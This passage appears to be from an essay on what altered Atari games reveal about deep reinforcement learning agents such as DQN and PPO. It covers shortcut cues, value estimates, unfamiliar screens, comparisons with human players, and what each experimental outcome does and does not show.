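They also point out that DQN's developers wrote in 2015 that agents must "generalize past experience to new situations". That makes it fair to test DQN on new situations.

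But even failing when the cars are stopped doesn't show that an agent understood nothing about Freeway. It might have learned never to step in front of a nearby car, which is a sensible rule in moving traffic but would leave it waiting forever beside a stopped car. Such an agent would have learned to avoid cars, but not that they are only dangerous when moving.

### New goals for the same game

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) makes a broader argument. It claims that people learn a model of a game, which they can use for almost any goal, whereas DQN learns which actions earn points. To bring out the difference, it asks the reader to imagine playing Frostbite with a new goal, such as:

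- getting the lowest possible score
- getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over
- beating a friend, but only just
- catching as many fish as possible
- touching every ice floe on the screen exactly once

The objects and rules stay the same, so a player who failed couldn't blame an unfamiliar version of the game.

A frozen DQN would almost certainly fail, but we would learn little from this that we don't already know from its design. It has no input that specifies the new goal. Each of its action values also combines points from all sources into one number. If one move leads to 200 points from fish and another leads to 200 points from ice, equally soon, both moves have the same value. Training therefore doesn't require the network to track which points came from fish.

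Reversing the agent's choices, so that it always picks the action with the lowest value, wouldn't necessarily get the lowest score either. Each value assumes that the agent will play as well as possible after the current move, rather than keep trying to lose points.

The new goals would be more useful for testing agents that can take a goal as input or plan with a learned model, such as Schema Networks. For DQN, an experimenter could use *HackAtari* to change the reward and measure how much training the agent needs compared with a network that starts from random weights.

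It would also be worth testing people on these goals, because the list is a thought experiment. People would understand the instruction to touch every floe exactly once, but they might not be very good at it.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* also predicted that changing the colour or appearance of objects would be devastating for DQN unless it was retrained. The prediction held for the repainted boxer in Boxing but not for Breakout with all-red bricks, where DQN scored slightly higher than usual.

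The original DQN was also a poor choice for showing a loss of skill in Frostbite, since even after 924 hours of play it reached less than 10% of a professional player's score. The DQN that Blüml and colleagues tested is a better choice because it beat the professional's average of 4,335 points in the default game. It did very badly once the ice stood still.

### When two rules earn the same reward

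One objection is that the training reward often can't distinguish the rule the experimenter had in mind from a shortcut. Suppose the agent should move to position $x$, and another cue $z$ always has the same value as $x$ during training. The agent learns to move to

$$w_x x+w_z z$$

where $w_x$ and $w_z$ are the weights it gives the two cues. Since $z=x$ throughout training, this equals $(w_x+w_z)x$. Any two weights that add up to 1 will therefore produce exactly the same moves and earn exactly the same reward.

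| Weight on $x$ | Weight on $z$ | Position in training, $x=z=140$ | Position in a variant, $x=140$, $z=80$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 140 | 110 |
| 0 | 1 | 140 | 80 |

The opponent's paddle in Pong is nearly a cue of this kind. Training gives the agent no reason to prefer the intended cue, so what it learns may depend on which cue is easier for the network to detect, or on chance. People are more likely to choose the intended cue because they already know something about balls and paddles.

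More varied training doesn't solve the problem if the two cues still appear together. *HackAtari* gives the example of CoinRun, a platform game that generates many different levels. The goal is to reach a coin, but agents learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin normally is.

Sometimes the training reward favours the unintended behaviour. In Kangaroo, agents earned points by punching monkeys and, according to *HackAtari*, never received the reward for finishing the level.

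This is a good reason not to blame the agent or its training method for learning the wrong rule. But the variant can still show which rule the agent learned, which is what the experimenter wants to know. If the agent moves to 80 in the table's variant, it was following $z$, even though nothing in training discouraged it from doing so.

PPO agents trained in default Pong lost badly in LazyEnemy, but those trained in LazyEnemy itself won easily. The training method and scoring were the same, so the second group won because they trained in a game where copying the opponent no longer worked. The same reward may therefore be enough to teach the intended rule when the training game rules out the shortcut, even if it may not be enough in one unchanging version of a game. The Pong results support this narrower conclusion rather than Blüml and colleagues' claim that reward alone is not enough to produce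 agents that truly understand.

### How a local change can alter every value

Another objection comes from what DQN learns. Rusu and colleagues point out that an action's value depends on the whole game, because it includes all the rewards that might follow. Write $Q^{\pi}_{M}(s,a)$ for the expected discounted reward in game $M$ from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. If game $M'$ has different rules or rewards, then in general

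$$Q^{\pi}_{M}(s,a)\neq Q^{\pi}_{M'}(s,a)$$

This can be true even in situations where the two games work in the same way.

In a small, hypothetical version of Freeway with two lanes, the chicken moves from the kerb to the lower lane, then the upper lane, then the far side, where it earns one point and the game ends. Rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay. In the default game, every move succeeds.

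In the variant, a car hits the chicken half the time as it leaves the upper lane and sends it back to the kerb. Nothing else changes. Let $v$ be the value of going up from the upper lane. Half the time, the chicken earns the point. The rest of the time, it is back at the kerb, two moves from the upper lane, where the value of going up is $0.9^2v=0.81v$. So

$$v=0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.9\times 0.81v$$

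which gives $v\approx 0.79$. The values of going up are then:

| Position | Default game | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Upper lane | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Lower lane | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Kerb | 0.81 | 0.64 |

All three values fall by 21%, although only the last move has changed. If the chicken's only other option is to stand still, going up remains the best move, so the agent will play well even though its estimates are wrong.

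Now suppose there is also a seed at the kerb, worth 0.7 points, and that eating it ends the game. In the default game, the chicken should cross, because 0.81 is more than 0.7. In the variant, it should eat the seed, because 0.64 is less than 0.7. The best action at the kerb has changed, although the kerb looks and works as before. A frozen agent would still cross and earn less than it could.

A person who had mastered the default game would also cross on their first try, since they couldn't know about the danger yet. The agent scored lower because it lacked information about the new game, so the lower score is no evidence that it misunderstood the default one.

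After a few collisions, the person would probably start eating the seed. An agent with a model could do the same by changing one number, the chance of a collision, and recalculating the rest. DQN would have to correct its estimates through new learning, step by step from the upper lane back to the kerb. So the objection explains why DQN fails, but it doesn't show that the critics are wrong. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* argues that DQN lacks a model it can update and reuse, and this failure is consistent with that.

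The objection also applies to some failures much better than others, because it matters only when a change alters which action is best in a situation that looks familiar. It fits the Space Invaders variants with faster bombs, where a position that used to be safe may now be dangerous. It does little to explain failures on LazyEnemy, where the ball moves as before and the player still has to get the paddle to the same place.

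PPO doesn't choose its actions by comparing values, so wrong value estimates can't directly cause it to fail in a test with frozen weights. Its policy may still be wrong for the new game, but the explanation has to be different from DQN's.

### Pictures the network has never seen

Rusu and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar screens applies especially to situations that can't occur in the training game. A variant may produce a picture so unusual that the network's response is more or less arbitrary. In that case, the failure is very weak evidence about the rule the agent follows in the normal game.

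The best reply is to change one cue and keep the rest of the picture as normal as possible, as LazyEnemy does. An edit that changes a similar number of pixels somewhere unimportant is also a useful control, as in Beylier and colleagues' Breakout experiment.

Even so, an edit that separates two cues will always produce some combinations that were rare or absent in training, so it helps to look at the kind of mistakes the agent makes. If the agent relies on $z$, it should go wherever $z$ is, but if it fails only because the picture is unfamiliar, its mistakes should have no consistent relation to $z$.

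An experimenter could pause the game in many positions, set $x$ and $z$ separately, and use the agent's movements to estimate $w_x$ and $w_z$. Starting with differences of only a pixel or two between $x$ and $z$ would be best, because those pictures closely resemble the ones in training. If the agent followed $z$ whether the difference was small or large, the unfamiliarity of the pictures would be an unlikely explanation for its behavior.

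An agent that fails because the pictures are unfamiliar still has a weakness, but a different one. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* suggests that representing objects and their physics could remove the need to retrain an agent when an object's appearance changes slightly. Such representations might help an agent that can't recognise its own boxer in red, but wouldn't necessarily help one that sees every object correctly and follows the wrong one.

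### Variants that are hard to learn

An agent may also fail because the variant is hard even for agents trained on it from the start. In Freeway m1d1, for example, Farebrother and colleagues' DQN agents couldn't cross the road after 50 million frames of training from scratch, so we can infer little about what the default-trained agents understood from their failure there.

"Hard" can mean two different things here. Rusu and colleagues call a variant harder for an agent if the policies it learns there score lower with the same amount of training. Blüml and colleagues instead decide what counts as a simplification by looking at people's scores. The results in *HackAtari* show that the two standards can disagree:

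| Variant | People, default → variant | PPO trained in the version it played, default → variant | Default-trained PPO in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 0.6 → −12.8 | 90.9 → 82.2 | 1.9 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 7,320 → 50,000 | 3,480 → 0 | 0 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 2,344 → 12,200 | 1,838 → 0 | 0 |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | −13.7 → −12.2 | 16.0 → 18.1 | −12.6 |

PPO can learn one-armed Boxing nearly as well as the normal game, so when agents trained on the normal game collapse in the one-armed version, that is good evidence that their policy depended on having both arms. But people also did worse with one arm, so it isn't obvious that a person would have coped. The human averages are rough, since some come from as few as three people.

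By contrast, Donkey Kong and Kangaroo became much easier for people but not for PPO, even when it trained on the altered versions. Agents trained on the default games may therefore have scored zero more because PPO rarely finds the reward at the top of the level than because of anything they learned from the barrels or monkeys.

Of these four, only LazyEnemy is no harder by either standard, which makes PPO's failure there the most informative.

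Comparing an agent with agents trained on the variant shows that the training method can produce a good player of the variant, but not that the default game contained enough information for an agent to learn to play the variant well. In Breakthru, the ball passes through the bricks, and an agent could not learn how that works from ordinary Breakout. LazyEnemy requires nothing new, because a player can learn everything about returning the ball from ordinary Pong.

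### Performance and competence

Linguists and developmental psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A good Pong player with a broken joystick will perform badly and lose, but is as competent as before.

Atari agents have handicaps in their input and memory. DQN, for example, receives a small grey picture and keeps only four screens in memory, which may be why it fails when the aliens are invisible.

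A fairer comparison, which would be easy to run, would give people the same handicaps as the agent. In Boxing, for example, the red boxer looks different from the opponent on a colour screen, but the two may look more alike in grey. If people who watched the network's 84-by-84 picture also lost track of their boxer, the agent's failure would look much less like a lack of understanding.

To test whether the agent still has a usable policy despite its visual problem, an experimenter could also freeze the later layers of the network, which choose the action, and retrain only the visual layers in the recoloured game. A second network with random later layers would serve as a control. If the original agent improved much faster than the control, its later layers probably still contained much of what it had learned about boxing.

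*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers scrutinize machines' performance far more than the human performance they compare it with. It uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do.

Ms. Pac-Man is a possible example. People also scored lower in the new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players may have been tired or may have learned a safe path that didn't work there, but treat the agents' losses as evidence of misaligned policies. Frozen agents can't get tired, and they lost a larger share of their scores than people did. But learning a path that works in only one maze is much the same mistake for a person as for a network. DQN also averaged 602 points in the new maze, not far below people's 674, so much of the gap between their losses comes from how well DQN had played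 in the original maze.

The title of Blüml and colleagues' paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, also claims less than it seems to, because the paper defines intelligence in a footnote as the ability to adapt to simplifications that people handle easily and these agents don't. By that definition, the title mostly restates the results.

*Anthropocentric bias* (2024), a paper on language models, suggests that this bias comes from a reasonable desire to avoid the opposite mistake of seeing human-like abilities on little evidence. It argues that replacing one bias with another doesn't make anyone impartial. For Atari agents, this means considering the same explanations for an agent's failure as for a person's, and ruling them out by experiment.

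Researchers also disagree about what human understanding consists of. In *Ingredients of intelligence*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) replied to commentaries on *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. Many commentators liked the paper's proposal, but they disagreed about whether people's knowledge forms coherent theories or only fragments of theories, and about whether it has to be symbolic.

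Both disagreements matter for altered games. If people know games only in fragments, then failing one variant doesn't distinguish an agent from people, and a better comparison is how many variants each can handle. And if a network can have a model without explicit symbols, the experimenter can't rule out a model by looking at the network's design. Behaviour in variants is better evidence, though the network may still contain useful knowledge that its policy doesn't use.

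### Recovery after brief training

Fine-tuning gives the agent a chance to learn in the variant, as people do, and a quick recovery suggests that it had learned something useful in the default game. To measure how much training it saved, let $n_T$ be the number of frames the trained agent needs to reach a chosen score in the variant, and $n_R$ the number that a network with random weights needs. The saving is

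$$1-\frac{n_T}{n_R}$$

If the trained agent needs 2 million frames and the random network needs 20 million, the saving is 90%.

A large saving still doesn't show that the agent understood the game. In Freeway, much of the benefit may come from the habit of pushing up.

The length of "brief" fine-tuning also matters. Farebrother and colleagues' earliest fine-tuning results come after 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play. An agent that needs 46 hours to adjust to different traffic hasn't shown anything like the flexibility of a person who notices within a minute or so that the cars have stopped. Farebrother and colleagues also tried methods designed to find starting weights that adapt quickly to new tasks, including MAML, but got no positive results in these games.

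Recovery is most informative when it is almost immediate. If an agent regains its score after a few games, too few to learn the variant from scratch, it probably already had most of the necessary skill.

### What each outcome permits

An agent that keeps its score on an altered game needs as much scrutiny as one that fails. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that tests designed for people often rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI systems, which may pass by memorising or by exploiting shortcuts. An agent may cope with one variant because its shortcut still works there, or because its input leaves out the change. Blüml and colleagues argue that if an agent trained only on the default game could handle enough variations, it would probably have learned the intended task. This is reasonable if the variations break many different shortcuts,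 but handling 20 colour changes would be little more evidence than handling one.

| Outcome | What it permits the experimenter to conclude | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls on a harder variant | The policy works less well there. If variant-trained agents do well, the policy was too specialised to the default game. | That the agent misunderstood the default game. The variant may require information that the default game never provided. |
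| The score falls on a simplification | The policy depended on something that the edit changed. If the edit changed one cue and a control edit did no harm, the agent probably relied on that cue. | That the agent has no model of the game, or that the same method couldn't learn the intended rule from different training. |
| The score recovers after brief training | The default training left something useful in the network, provided that a network with random weights takes longer to reach the same score. | That the original policy was sound. The useful part may be visual features or a simple habit. |
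| The score holds up | The policy did not depend much on the feature that changed. | That the agent understands the game. It may rely on a shortcut that this variant leaves intact. |
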